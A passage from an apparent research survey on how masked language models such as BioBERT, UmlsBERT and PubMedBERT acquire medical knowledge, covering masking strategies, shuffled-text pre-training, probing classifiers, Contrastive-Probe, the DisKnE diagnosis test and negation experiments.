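Here $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of the disease name, $a$ is the aspect, and $z_t$ is the model's score for $x_t$ before the softmax. The first two terms are the ordinary masked-word loss. The last term, with $\beta$ set to 10, encourages higher scores for the correct tokens.

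This training has the model predict a disease from a description, as in diagnosis. It also hides every token of the disease's name in the question, so the model cannot predict "infarction" from a visible "myocardial" beside it. However, at least 51.4% of the passages include the disease's name, which the model could copy.

He and colleagues gave this training to six models and then fine-tuned them. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points on MEDIQA-2019, a test of choosing good answers to health questions, and by 0.9 points on MedNLI, the test of whether one clinical statement follows from another. Scores for finding disease names in text rose by less than half a point on average, and BioBERT's fell slightly on one of the two datasets.

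ALBERT, a general-purpose successor to BERT, scored 76.54% on the health questions in MEDIQA-2019 without the extra training. Training it on the same passages raised its accuracy to 77.06% with ordinary random masking and to 79.49% with the disease and aspect hidden, so most of the gain came from choosing what to hide. ALBERT's original pre-training had already included Wikipedia, which suggests that random masking had left something in those articles unlearned. The disease name seems to have been the important part, because training ALBERT to recover only the aspect lowered its accuracy to 72.90%.

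This is some of the best evidence that the choice of hidden words affects what a model learns about diseases, but the difference is small. The full method beat random masking by 2.43 points, or about 27 of the test's 1,107 candidate answers, while random masking had slightly higher precision (85.18% against 84.02%). The extra training also presents a question followed by a passage, much like the health-question tests, where the gains were largest, so some of the improvement may come from practice with this format.

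### Accepting synonyms as correct answers

The ordinary loss treats "pulmonary" as a wrong answer if the writer used "lungs", although the UMLS assigns both words to the same concept. Michalopoulos and colleagues changed this in UmlsBERT. Their loss counts every word in the vocabulary that shares a UMLS identifier with the hidden word as correct:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i}\Big[h_i \log y_i + (1-h_i)\log(1-y_i)\Big]$$

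In this formula, $h_i$ is 1 if word $i$ belongs to the same concept as the hidden word and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the model's probability for that word. (The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.)

Each word now has its own target, so the model can give "lung", "lungs" and "pulmonary" high probabilities at the same time. This teaches terminology directly, but the model is no longer trained to match how often writers use each word. The loss even rewards predicting "lungs" in place of "pulmonary" in "pulmonary disease", where it would be ungrammatical.

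UmlsBERT also uses the type of each medical word. Before the first layer, the model adds a vector for one of 44 UMLS types, such as "body part", to the word's own vector. Michalopoulos and colleagues expected this to help with words that appear too rarely in the text for the model to learn much about them.

UmlsBERT started from ClinicalBERT and raised the MedNLI score from 81.2% to 83.0%. It also scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than ClinicalBERT on four tests of extracting information from clinical text. Removing the word types lowered UmlsBERT's MedNLI score to 82.3% and its other scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The types therefore explain less than half of the improvement on MedNLI.

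The new loss may explain the rest, but UmlsBERT also trained on MIMIC-III for a million more steps than ClinicalBERT. The paper doesn't compare it with a version trained for those steps with the ordinary loss. The extra training could well have helped on MedNLI, whose examples are based on MIMIC-III notes. The words that UmlsBERT represents with similar vectors are better evidence for the new loss. The closest matches included "pedal" for "feet" and "lump" for "mass", which the other three models in the comparison did not produce.

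### Masking and next-word prediction

All the models so far learned by filling in hidden words, so comparing them cannot show whether masking itself is necessary. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this by training models of the same design on the same 100 billion tokens of general English, some by masking and others by next-word prediction. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds as encoders, letting the models use the text on both sides of each word. The table gives average scores out of 100 for models with 610 million parameters. Those trained by masking had a masking rate of 40%.

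| Task | Masked words | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 87.00 | 83.58 |
| Finding names in text | 92.21 | 92.69 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 62.77 | 42.09 |
| Searching documents | 79.55 | 76.20 |

Masking was clearly better for question answering, although much of the gap comes from one unusual test in which the model fills a blank with a name from the passage. The masked model scored 39.93 on it, and the next-word model scored 0.42. Without that test, the gap falls from about 21 points to 11. Next-word prediction was slightly better at finding names, the task in the table closest to extracting diagnoses and drug names from medical records.

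The next-word model also learned faster at first. After 2,000 training steps, it scored 73.6 on sentence classification and the masked model scored 68.2, probably because the next-word model gets a training signal from every token. By 40,000 steps, the masked model was ahead, with 86.4 to 83.5. For the same amount of computing, training on next-word prediction first and then on masking worked better than masking alone.

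This comparison changes both the prediction task and the available context, because the next-word models had only the text on the left during pre-training. It therefore can't show whether masking helps because the model predicts hidden words or because it learns to use the text on both sides. The two-stage results suggest that much of what a model learns from next-word prediction remains useful after it switches to masking.

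These results fit the earlier derivation, which also applies to next-word prediction. Masked-word and next-word prediction should therefore both teach a model that hepatitis and abdominal pain are associated, if the text links them. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not test medical knowledge, so this is an inference from theory and results on general English.

### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models write text by filling in a row of masks over several steps, using the tokens from earlier steps as context. In pre-training, the share of hidden tokens varies from almost none to all of them, so the model trains on both filling small gaps and writing with little or no context.

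BERT's fixed 15% masking rate is close to one point in this range, but the newer systems can be far larger than BERT. LLaDA2.0, a 2025 system cited in *Mask Is What DLLM Needs* (2026), has 100 billion parameters, about 900 times as many as standard BERT. A larger model may score higher on a medical test for reasons unrelated to masking, so a high score would not by itself show that masked training is a better way to learn medical facts. Showing that would require a comparison with a next-word model of similar size, trained on the same text.

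*Block Diffusion for Longitudinal EHR* (2026) applies block diffusion, a variant of this approach, to patients' records over time and examines the trade-offs between accuracy, efficiency and representations. Block diffusion generates a sequence one block at a time, filling in the masks within each block before moving to the next. It therefore lies between filling masks anywhere in a text and generating one token at a time.

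### Training on shuffled sentences

Masked training could teach a model how sentences express facts, or mainly which words tend to occur together. Sinha, Jia and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021). They trained models of RoBERTa's design on Wikipedia and books, with the words in every sentence shuffled so that none kept its original position. A shuffled sentence about hepatitis would still contain "abdominal" and "pain", but not the grammar connecting them to the disease.

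After fine-tuning on normal sentences, the model pre-trained on shuffled text scored only 3.3 points lower on average than one pre-trained on normal text. When Sinha and colleagues kept runs of up to four words together, the gap fell to 1.3 points. They also pre-trained a model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removed nearly all information about which words occur together. It scored 18 points lower than the normal model. They concluded that patterns of co-occurrence explain most of the benefit of masked pre-training on these tasks.

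However, the differences were much larger when Sinha and colleagues tested the models' predictions directly, without fine-tuning. In one test, the model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb to fill a blank, so guessing would score 50%. The normal model scored 91% and the shuffled one scored 59%. During fine-tuning, the shuffled models must have learned some of the word order they needed, because they usually did worse when Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well.

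*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shuffled text had kept some information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also ended up side by side again by chance. A simple classifier trained on the shuffled model's representations identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for a model with no information about position.

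Ravishankar and colleagues also chose harder tasks, some of which depend more on who did what to whom. In one, the model must work out whom "he" refers to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The shuffled model scored 62.9% on this task and the normal model 73.5%. Across the tasks that were more sensitive to context, the average difference was 8.1 points.

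Many distinctions in clinical notes depend on word order. "Fever but no cough" and "cough but no fever" contain the same words, and so do "the rash began before the drug" and "the drug began before the rash". A model that has learned only which words occur together could link fever with cough, or the drug with the rash, but could not tell the two statements in either pair apart.

It is less clear whether shuffled text can teach facts as well as normal text. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024) tested the models from Sinha and colleagues on analogies based on Wikidata, such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA". Shuffling made only a slight difference. But the model trained on randomly drawn words also scored close to the normal one, although its training text had almost no information about which city belongs to which country. The analogies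 must therefore be partly solvable without knowing the facts, perhaps because related names share words. This makes the scores weak evidence that the shuffled models learned those facts.

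## What the internal representations contain

Blank-filling tests measure only a model's final output. To answer correctly, a model has to link the disease with the symptom, choose the wording that the database uses and often compose a name from several tokens. The score does not show which of these steps failed, so a model's internal representations may contain a link that its guesses do not express. Researchers look for such links by comparing the representations of questions and possible answers, or by training a small classifier to extract information from the representations.

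### Facts that do not reach the output

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, tested each of standard BERT's twelve layers on LAMA's general-knowledge questions. BERT's blank-filling layer works only with the last layer's output, so they trained a new one for each layer on Wikipedia text and kept BERT's parameters fixed. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", the tenth layer's top prediction was "Philadelphia", the correct answer, but the last layer ranked it 26th. The last layer missed 18% of the facts that at least one layer got right on LAMA's largest set of questions, and about a third on the other sets.

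Some of the additional facts may be lucky guesses, since testing twelve layers gives twelve chances to find the right answer. Only 7% of the relations in the largest set had a middle layer that did significantly better than the last one. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of generative models that interpret medical images, shows that picking the best layer can inflate results. A classifier trained on one model's best layer detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with an AUC of 0.634, but this fell to 0.578 when the researchers chose the layer without using the test cases. Using cleaner labels, the study still found that a classifier could detect pneumothorax from the last-layer representations of two models that recognised almost no cases in their answers, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75.

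Larger generative models also seem to hold general facts that they do not express. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measured how often correct answers scored above incorrect ones in three such models. They did so 40% more often on average when the scores came from a classifier that read the models' internal representations than when they came from the models' output probabilities. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Part of the gap may arise because the classifier was trained on about 2,000 similar questions, while the output probabilities were used without such training.

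### Contrastive-Probe

Meng, Liu and colleagues, who introduced MedLAMA in *Rewire-then-Probe*, developed Contrastive-Probe to test medical models without blank-filling. It compares the model's vector (list of numbers) for a question with its vectors for possible answers. This works badly with an ordinary masked language model because its vectors for unrelated texts all point in nearly the same direction, as Liu, Vulić and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fast, Effective, and Self-Supervised*. They found that brief extra training spreads the vectors out, and Contrastive-Probe adapts their method.

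A program takes 10,000 random sentences from PubMed text and hides the second half of each one. In the paper's example, "Social-distancing largely reduces coronavirus infections" becomes the question "Social-distancing largely ___" and the answer "reduces coronavirus infections". The model turns each half into a single vector, and training brings the two halves of a sentence closer together than halves of different sentences. The loss for a batch of $N$ questions is:

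$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i),f(x_i^{+}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x_j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i),f(x_j))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $f$ converts text into a vector, $x_i$ is a question, $x_i^{+}$ is its answer, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the questions and answers in the batch that the model compares it with. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.03, that magnifies small differences. The loss uses a softmax like the one in blank-filling, but over pieces of text instead of a vocabulary. If there are only two candidates, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8, the closer one gets a probability of 97%. The loss is then about 0.04 if that candidate is the correct answer and 3.4 if it is not.

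Training stops after 200 steps, which take less than a minute on two graphics cards. The model then converts the test question, such as "Entecavir may prevent ___", into a vector, does the same for every candidate medical name, and ranks the names by their similarity to the question. Meng and colleagues could include PubMedBERT because the model does not have to generate a name or use a blank-filling layer.

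The table gives average scores on MedLAMA over ten random samples of training sentences. The last two columns leave out questions that share words with their answers, such as "Magnesium Chloride may prevent ___", where the answer is "Magnesium Deficiency".

| Model | All questions, Acc@1 (%) | All questions, Acc@10 (%) | No shared words, Acc@1 (%) | No shared words, Acc@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
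| BERT | 1.95 | 6.96 | 0.67 | 3.27 |
| ClinicalBERT | 1.83 | 8.64 | 0.71 | 5.45 |
| BioBERT | 3.28 | 15.46 | 2.14 | 12.59 |
| SciBERT | 3.64 | 18.11 | 2.14 | 14.64 |
| BlueBERT | 4.87 | 19.87 | 4.12 | 18.18 |
| PubMedBERT | 5.71 | 24.31 | 4.49 | 21.74 |
| SapBERT | 7.80 | 30.41 | 5.15 | 26.09 |

These scores are much higher than those from blank-filling, where BioBERT's Acc@10 was 3.03% even with a list of possible answers. They are still low, since PubMedBERT's first answer was wrong about 94% of the time. SapBERT is a version of PubMedBERT trained on synonyms from the UMLS, which is also the source of MedLAMA's questions, so its lead is weaker evidence of what models learn from masked training.

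Shared words account for much of BERT's score. Its Acc@1 was about two-thirds lower on questions without them, while PubMedBERT's was about a fifth lower. ClinicalBERT did worse than BioBERT, which was probably its starting point, so further training on hospital notes may have made these facts harder to find. Many of MedLAMA's questions are about genes and cells, which intensive care notes rarely discuss. UmlsBERT, which started from ClinicalBERT, did somewhat better, with 2.94% and 11.64% on all questions.

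Blank-filling sometimes finds more facts than Contrastive-Probe. On BioLAMA's Wikidata questions, BioBERT had an Acc@5 of 4.51% with Contrastive-Probe and 11.20% with blank-filling and hand-written prompts. For Bio-LM, the figures were 18.74% and 25.92%. PubMedBERT reached 35.14%, the highest Acc@5 in the comparison, but it has no blank-filling score, so it is unclear how much of this is due to Contrastive-Probe. A low score on either kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

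### Similar names and the expert check

A cell biologist checked MedLAMA's automatic marking by grading PubMedBERT's answers from Contrastive-Probe. The paper's total is 33 correct answers, 20 more than matched the UMLS, but it seems to include three answers that matched the UMLS and that the biologist rated only "related".

At least seven of the 20 additional answers largely repeat the question. For the question of what a post-transplant lymphoid disorder "may have", the biologist accepted six names for that disorder or close relatives of it. The biologist also accepted "Tuberin" as the gene that encodes the protein tuberin. A search for similar vectors could find such names even if the vectors contained no facts about the disorder or the protein. The 20 additional answers therefore probably overstate how many medical facts the automatic marking missed.

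Similar names may also affect the results for individual layers. Meng and colleagues removed upper layers from the models and repeated the test. Accuracy stayed high without the last layer but dropped sharply without the last three. However, on one relation, which links an abnormal structure to a disease, PubMedBERT scored over 15% with only its first three layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that different layers suit different kinds of facts. A simpler explanation is that the questions for this relation often contain most of the answer. In their example, the question contains "posttraumatic arteriovenous fistula" and the answer is "traumatic arteriovenous fistula".

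### Whether the brief training teaches the answers

Contrastive-Probe changes the model's parameters before the test, so some correct answers could come from this added training. Meng and colleagues reply that the training used no database facts, and that sentences from Wikipedia worked about as well as sentences from PubMed. If the model had been learning medical facts from the PubMed sentences, replacing them with Wikipedia sentences should have lowered the scores.

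Other experiments support this reply. Liu and colleagues used their similar method to train BERT on random strings of letters and digits, which contain no facts. The correlation between its similarity scores for English words and people's ratings rose from 0.267 to as much as 0.481, compared with 0.556 after training on real words. Wallat and colleagues found that BERT learns facts slowly even from sentences that state them. One pass over the facts in two of LAMA's question sets raised accuracy from 10% to 11% on one and from 29% to 44% on the other. Ten passes raised it to 96% and 87%. A short round of training on unrelated sentences is therefore unlikely to have taught BERT many of MedLAMA's answers.

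But the training may make a model better at matching similar names. Liu and colleagues tested whether PubMedBERT could match disease names in scientific papers to database entries. Its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 90.9%, close to SapBERT's 92.0%, after it was trained on 10,000 medical names with no synonyms labelled. On patients' posts, where a drug's everyday name may look nothing like its official one, PubMedBERT reached only 59.0% and SapBERT 70.5%. Liu and colleagues concluded that their method captures the form of medical names well, but that harder synonyms require outside knowledge.

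PubMedBERT's Acc@10 of 21.74% on MedLAMA questions that share no words with their answers suggests that its representations contain more than spelling. Running Contrastive-Probe on a network with random parameters would have helped to show how much more. Comparing the models partly makes up for the lack of this test. After the same kind of brief training, PubMedBERT found far more answers than BERT, most likely because of its medical pre-training.

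### Classifiers that learn the task themselves

Training a classifier on a model's representations leaves the model unchanged, but the classifier can learn the answers. For example, if the vector for "tamoxifen" is different from every other word's, a classifier with enough parameters can memorise that it belongs to a drug, even if the vectors for drugs have nothing in common. Lehman and colleagues had a related problem when their classifier learned from its labelled examples which conditions were common.

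Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Their main task was to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random. A word keeps its random label wherever it appears, so a classifier can learn the labels, but only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as:

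$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could memorise almost any labels. Reducing its hidden units to 10 lowered its control score to 80.6% but barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

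Selectivity can also change which layer appears better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer was more accurate because it made individual words easier to recognise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still presents control tasks as a check on classifiers of this kind. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the classifier. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that the method had little ability to learn a task by itself. The representations may have contained enough information about individual words to make even random labels easy to recover. Low selectivity therefore makes a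 result ambiguous but does not prove that the information is absent.

### Genes, variants, drugs and diseases

In *Transformers and the Representation of Biomedical Background Knowledge*, Wysocki, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied BioBERT and BioMegatron, another model trained on PubMed, using facts from CIViC, a database of how genetic variants affect the response to cancer drugs. They put the names of genes, variants, drugs and diseases into template sentences, averaged the vectors for the pieces of each name, and trained 50 linear classifiers to identify the type of each name from the average. The classifiers did better on the real types than on random labels, used as a control, so they were not merely memorising.

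The vectors also formed groups by type. In sentences that paired two names, a typical group from BioBERT was 94% one type, compared with 91% for BioMegatron and 88% for ordinary BERT. Wysocki and colleagues took this as evidence that the models represent basic biomedical categories.

The template sentences could explain much of this result. In the longer template, "[variant] of [gene] identified in [disease] is associated with [drug]", each type always has the same position. A model could distinguish drugs from diseases by their place in the sentence, without recognising any of the names. Even for ordinary BERT, the groups for this template were at least 99% one type, apart from one group that mixed genes with variants. Random labels would not reveal the problem, because the representation does contain information about position. One remedy is to test the vectors before the first layer, which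 do not yet include information from the surrounding words. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) does this for groups of drugs in two generative models.

Identifying tamoxifen as a drug doesn't require knowing which cancers respond to it. The groups hardly separated true pairs from false ones. In the three models without fine-tuning, the more common label made up 55% to 57% of a typical group, compared with about 50% by chance. The groups did little better at separating drug resistance from sensitivity. Grouping detects only the strongest patterns, so a classifier trained on these labels might have found more, but Wysocki and colleagues used their classifiers only to identify entity types.

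Both models were also fine-tuned to judge the relations directly. BioBERT distinguished true drug–variant pairs from false ones with an AUC of 0.834. This fell to 0.590 on a balanced test, which excluded pairs with names that nearly always appeared in only true or only false pairs. The AUC of a simple method without pre-training fell from 0.771 to 0.486, about the level of guessing. Pre-training therefore seems to have helped a little, but much of BioBERT's original score came from learning which names usually appeared in true pairs. For drugs that appeared in 15 true pairs during training, its average error was below 0.1 on new true pairs and above 0.7 on false ones.

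Both models did better at predicting whether a variant makes a particular cancer resistant or sensitive to a drug. On the balanced test, BioBERT scored 0.806, BioMegatron 0.826 and the simple method 0.753. There was no sign that the models were more accurate when the evidence was stronger. On the 16 best-supported relations, a small sample, BioBERT scored 0.75, the same as the simple method.

Fine-tuning also disrupted the groups. In the sentences with two names, the share of a typical group belonging to a single type fell from 94% to 73% for BioBERT and from 91% to 76% for BioMegatron. Wallat and colleagues similarly found that BERT lost general facts whenever they fine-tuned it. A medical model that lacks a fact after fine-tuning may still have learned it in pre-training.

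### Which words drive a prediction

Finding information in a representation does not show that the model uses it to fill a blank. In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) studied what models rely on to fill one. They took Wikipedia sentences that state a fact from Wikidata, such as when Columbus died, and hid the answer. They then hid some of the remaining words and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

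They compared four ways of choosing additional words to hide, always hiding the same number in a given sentence. The informative words are those that determine the answer according to the database, here "Columbus" and "died". The other choices were the words nearest to the blank, the words that co-occur most strongly with the answer across Wikipedia, and random words. The table gives the results for standard BERT.

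| Additional words hidden | Correct first guesses (%) | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | – |
| Random words | 26.7 | 9.5 |
| Informative words | 22.1 | 14.2 |
| Words that tend to occur with the answer | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Nearest words | 2.7 | 33.6 |

Hiding the informative words, those that determine a fact, lowered accuracy by only about 5 points more than hiding random ones, while hiding the nearest words removed nearly all correct answers. The effects ranked in the same order in larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa. A large BERT trained with whole-word masking depended even more on nearby and frequently co-occurring words than the ordinary large BERT did, and less on the informative ones.

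Removing the nearest words also removes grammatical cues, so part of the effect may come from making the sentence hard to read rather than from removing a shortcut. About 44% of the informative words were also among those that tend to occur with the answer. The difference between these two categories is small, so the experiment is better evidence that BERT depends on nearby words than that it relies more on co-occurrence than on facts.

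*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) provides more direct evidence, from a causal analysis, that models use shortcuts based on co-occurrence. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in ___" with a place that often appears with Obama's name, ignoring "born". In medicine, such shortcuts could lead a model to confuse a drug's uses with its side effects. Aspirin often appears in text with both headache, which it treats, and stomach bleeding, which it can cause, so a model has to use the verb to tell them apart.

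Li and colleagues also tested whether these habits affect recall when the wording changes. They asked about the same facts with several short templates and scored the models on accuracy and consistency. Models scored higher on facts for which they had depended more on the informative words in the Wikipedia sentence, and lower where they had depended more on the nearest words. The facts were general, not medical, but the result suggests why a model can recover a hidden word in a familiar kind of clinical note and still fail when a question words the same fact differently.

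## Controlled tests of reasoning from findings to disease

A model can often identify the right disease from which words occur together, because writers tend to mention a disease near its symptoms. This works poorly when several diseases share the same symptoms, or when a small word such as "no" reverses a sentence's meaning. DisKnE, a test by Alghanmi and colleagues, checks whether models can distinguish diseases with similar symptoms. Other tests change one detail of a sentence and check whether the model's answer changes too.

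### Guessing the answer without the findings

DisKnE is based on MedNLI, which tests whether one clinical statement follows from another. Doctors read a sentence about a patient, called the premise, and wrote the second statements, called hypotheses. A model should need both to choose the right label, but *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced MedNLI, reports that a simple classifier scored an F1 of 61.9 from the hypothesis alone, well above what guessing among three labels would produce. The same classifier scored 67.0 and 53.9 on two tests of general English, so the doctors' expertise did not prevent their hypotheses from hinting at the answers.

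The classifier succeeds because people who write many examples on request tend to word true, false and uncertain statements differently. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) confirmed that MedNLI contains these wording clues and split the dataset into easy and difficult parts. A small gain on MedNLI after a change in pre-training could therefore come from better use of the clues.

Alghanmi and colleagues noticed another weakness in MedNLI. The same diseases appear in its training and test examples. One model had reached 98% accuracy on MEDIQA-NLI, a smaller test of the same kind, and they doubted that this score reflected medical reasoning.

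### How DisKnE works

They collected the examples from both tests in which the hypothesis states that the patient has a disease and follows from the premise, then sorted them by hand according to the knowledge each one requires. In 112 examples, a reader has to infer the disease from symptoms, as with the patient whose chest heaviness, left-arm pain and sweating point to an acute coronary syndrome. Others require inferring it from treatments, test results or procedures. In the remaining 259, the premise already names the disease in some form, so the reader only needs to know the terminology.

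As a first safeguard, a program created the wrong answers by replacing each correct diagnosis with the ten most similar diseases, using vectors built from insurance claims, clinical notes and journal articles. It skipped broader and narrower names for the correct disease, since these could also be true of the patient. Every substitute was also a correct answer elsewhere in the test, so a model could not reject it just for being unusual.

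DisKnE also keeps a model from learning about the disease being tested during fine-tuning. Alghanmi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each disease and removed every training example that mentioned the disease or any of its UMLS synonyms. If the classifier for acute coronary syndrome recognises the condition from clinical findings, it cannot have learned that link from DisKnE's examples of the condition.

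Finally, they cut each hypothesis down to the bare name of the disease, so "The patient has symptoms of acute coronary syndrome" becomes "acute coronary syndrome". With the original wording, ClinicalBERT scored 54 on the symptom examples with the premise and 53 without it. On the examples about test results, it scored 37 with the premise and 42 without it. With bare names, its score on the symptom examples was 49 with the premise and 23 without it.

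### Results on DisKnE

The table gives F1 scores averaged over diseases, with more weight for diseases with more examples. The last column is for a version of ClinicalBERT whose only input was the disease's name.

| Inference | Positive examples | BERT | BioBERT | SciBERT | ClinicalBERT | ClinicalBERT, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms to disease | 112 | 51 | 47 | 49 | 49 | 23 |
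| Treatments to disease | 60 | 45 | 54 | 51 | 51 | 24 |
| Tests to disease | 116 | 31 | 32 | 37 | 31 | 17 |
| Procedures to disease | 70 | 44 | 36 | 55 | 40 | 14 |
| Terminology | 259 | 72 | 76 | 75 | 74 | 22 |

A classifier that always answered "yes" would find every true case, but only one in eleven of its answers would be right. Its F1 would be

$$100 \times \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{11} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{11} + 1} \approx 17$$

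All four models did much better than this on symptoms, and ClinicalBERT gained 26 points from seeing the premise. So the models do use the findings. They were still far better at terminology, where they scored from 72 to 76. Alghanmi and colleagues suggest that predicting masked words may not be an ideal way to learn medical knowledge.

Medical pre-training made no visible difference on symptoms. BERT had the highest score, but the gap between the models was about as large as the variation between training runs of the same model. Alghanmi and colleagues think BERT benefits from pre-training on Wikipedia, whose articles on diseases describe symptoms more than research papers do. Papers contain more about treatments and procedures, which would fit BERT's low score on treatments and SciBERT's lead on procedures.

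Scores differed greatly between diseases, which the averages don't show. On symptoms, the models scored between 67 and 100 for pneumonia, but three of the four scored 0 for myocardial infarction and the fourth, SciBERT, scored 19. For acute coronary syndrome, the diagnosis in the chest-pain example, scores ranged from 0 to 33. Heart conditions share many symptoms, so similar wrong answers should cause the most trouble there.

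But poor reasoning from symptoms can't fully explain the low scores, because the models also scored only 21 to 25 for myocardial infarction on the terminology examples, where the premise already names the disease. Some of the diagnoses marked wrong may also have been right. Coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, is neither a broader nor a narrower name for a heart attack, but it causes most of them. If DisKnE offered it as a wrong answer for a patient having a heart attack, a model that accepted it would lose points for a reasonable answer.

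### Random wrong diagnoses

Alghanmi and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen wrong diagnoses. Scores on symptoms rose from 49 to 66 for ClinicalBERT, from 47 to 59 for BioBERT, from 49 to 59 for SciBERT and from 51 to 56 for BERT. Scores on terminology rose by at most two points.

ClinicalBERT rose from level with the others to first place, and BERT fell from first to last. ClinicalBERT seems to have learned from hospital notes which general kind of disease a set of symptoms suggests, such as a heart problem rather than an infection, but not how to choose between similar heart problems. Testing with only random wrong answers would have suggested that medical pre-training clearly improves diagnosis from symptoms.

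### What DisKnE leaves open

The test is small, with 112 symptom examples covering at least 21 diseases. A typical disease has about five examples and some have only two, so the scores for single diseases are erratic. All four models scored 67 on symptoms for "congestive heart failure", while three of them scored 0 for "heart failure". All four scored 100 on terminology for "heart failure" but no more than 37 for "congestive heart failure". The two terms name almost the same condition, so these gaps are unlikely to reflect real differences in the models' clinical knowledge.

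Some of the answers labelled correct are also uncertain. In the paper's examples, which imitate the real ones to protect patients' data, a patient who starts taking two cough and cold medicines "has sinus disease", and one with a large bleed in the brain "has an aneurysm". A doctor might hesitate over both. Alghanmi and colleagues did not report doctors' scores on DisKnE, so it is unclear how far a score of 50 is below a realistic maximum.

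Another limitation is that DisKnE measures fine-tuned classifiers, so a low score does not prove that the pre-trained model lacked the knowledge. Chang and Bergen left fine-tuned models out of their survey, partly because fine-tuning can make a model rely on accidental patterns in the labelled examples. Comparing masked-token probabilities for the right and wrong diagnoses would have avoided this problem, though long disease names would have made this difficult.

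DisKnE also cannot distinguish inference from adding up associations between single symptoms and heart disease. One check would be to remove the heaviness, arm pain and sweating from the chest-pain example and see whether the model then rates a strained muscle as more likely than heart disease. Because the answers are only yes or no, the test also does not show whether a model accounts for how common a disease is, as the earlier Bayes example requires.

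### Adding "not" to a sentence

Changing one detail gives a more direct test because everything else the model relies on stays the same. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, did this with LAMA, the test of general knowledge. They added "not" or a similar word to its sentences, producing 42,867 negated sentences, and compared the models' guesses for the negated and original versions.

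Adding "not" to a sentence often left the guesses unchanged. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the second. In the largest group of questions, about 20,000 facts, standard BERT gave the same first answer to both versions 52% of the time. The rank correlation between its two lists of guesses was 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. Replacing the subject of a sentence, for example Einstein with Newton, usually changed the order more than adding "not" did.

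BERT sometimes handled negation sensibly. For example, it completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota" and the negated version with "Ferrari", which makes a true sentence.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for models to learn from them. Their follow-up experiment suggests that rarity is not the only cause. They trained a new BERT on invented facts, with as many negative sentences as positive ones. The model should have been able to infer, for example, that something described as good was "not bad". It recalled about 90% of the sentences it had seen but completed only about 20% of the new ones correctly. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. A model can therefore classify negated sentences perfectly after fine-tuning even if it was poor at predicting masked words in them before.

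This matters for medicine because clinical notes contain many negative statements. In the training part of one standard collection of hospital notes, doctors had ruled out 1,596 of the 7,073 conditions mentioned, or 23%. If models struggle with negation mainly because they see too few examples, those trained on such notes should handle it better than BERT does. The results with invented facts suggest that more examples might not be enough.

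### A stricter negation test

One reasonable objection to negated questions of this kind is that they have no clear correct answer. Almost anything can complete "A robin is not a ___", whereas "A robin is a ___" has only a few good answers. The model's strong association between robins and birds may also outweigh the effect of "not" on its prediction. A medical version such as "Hepatitis does not cause ___" would have both problems.

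In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) avoided them by putting all the necessary information in the text, as in "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." They kept only cases in which the model's first guess repeated the verb, here "smoke". Then they negated one of the sentences, which makes the repetition contradictory. As controls, they negated both sentences or added "very", which leaves the repetition consistent. The table shows how often the first guess was no longer the repeated verb.

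| Change | Should the guess change? | BERT, standard (%) | BERT, large (%) | RoBERTa, standard (%) | RoBERTa, large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence negated | Yes | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
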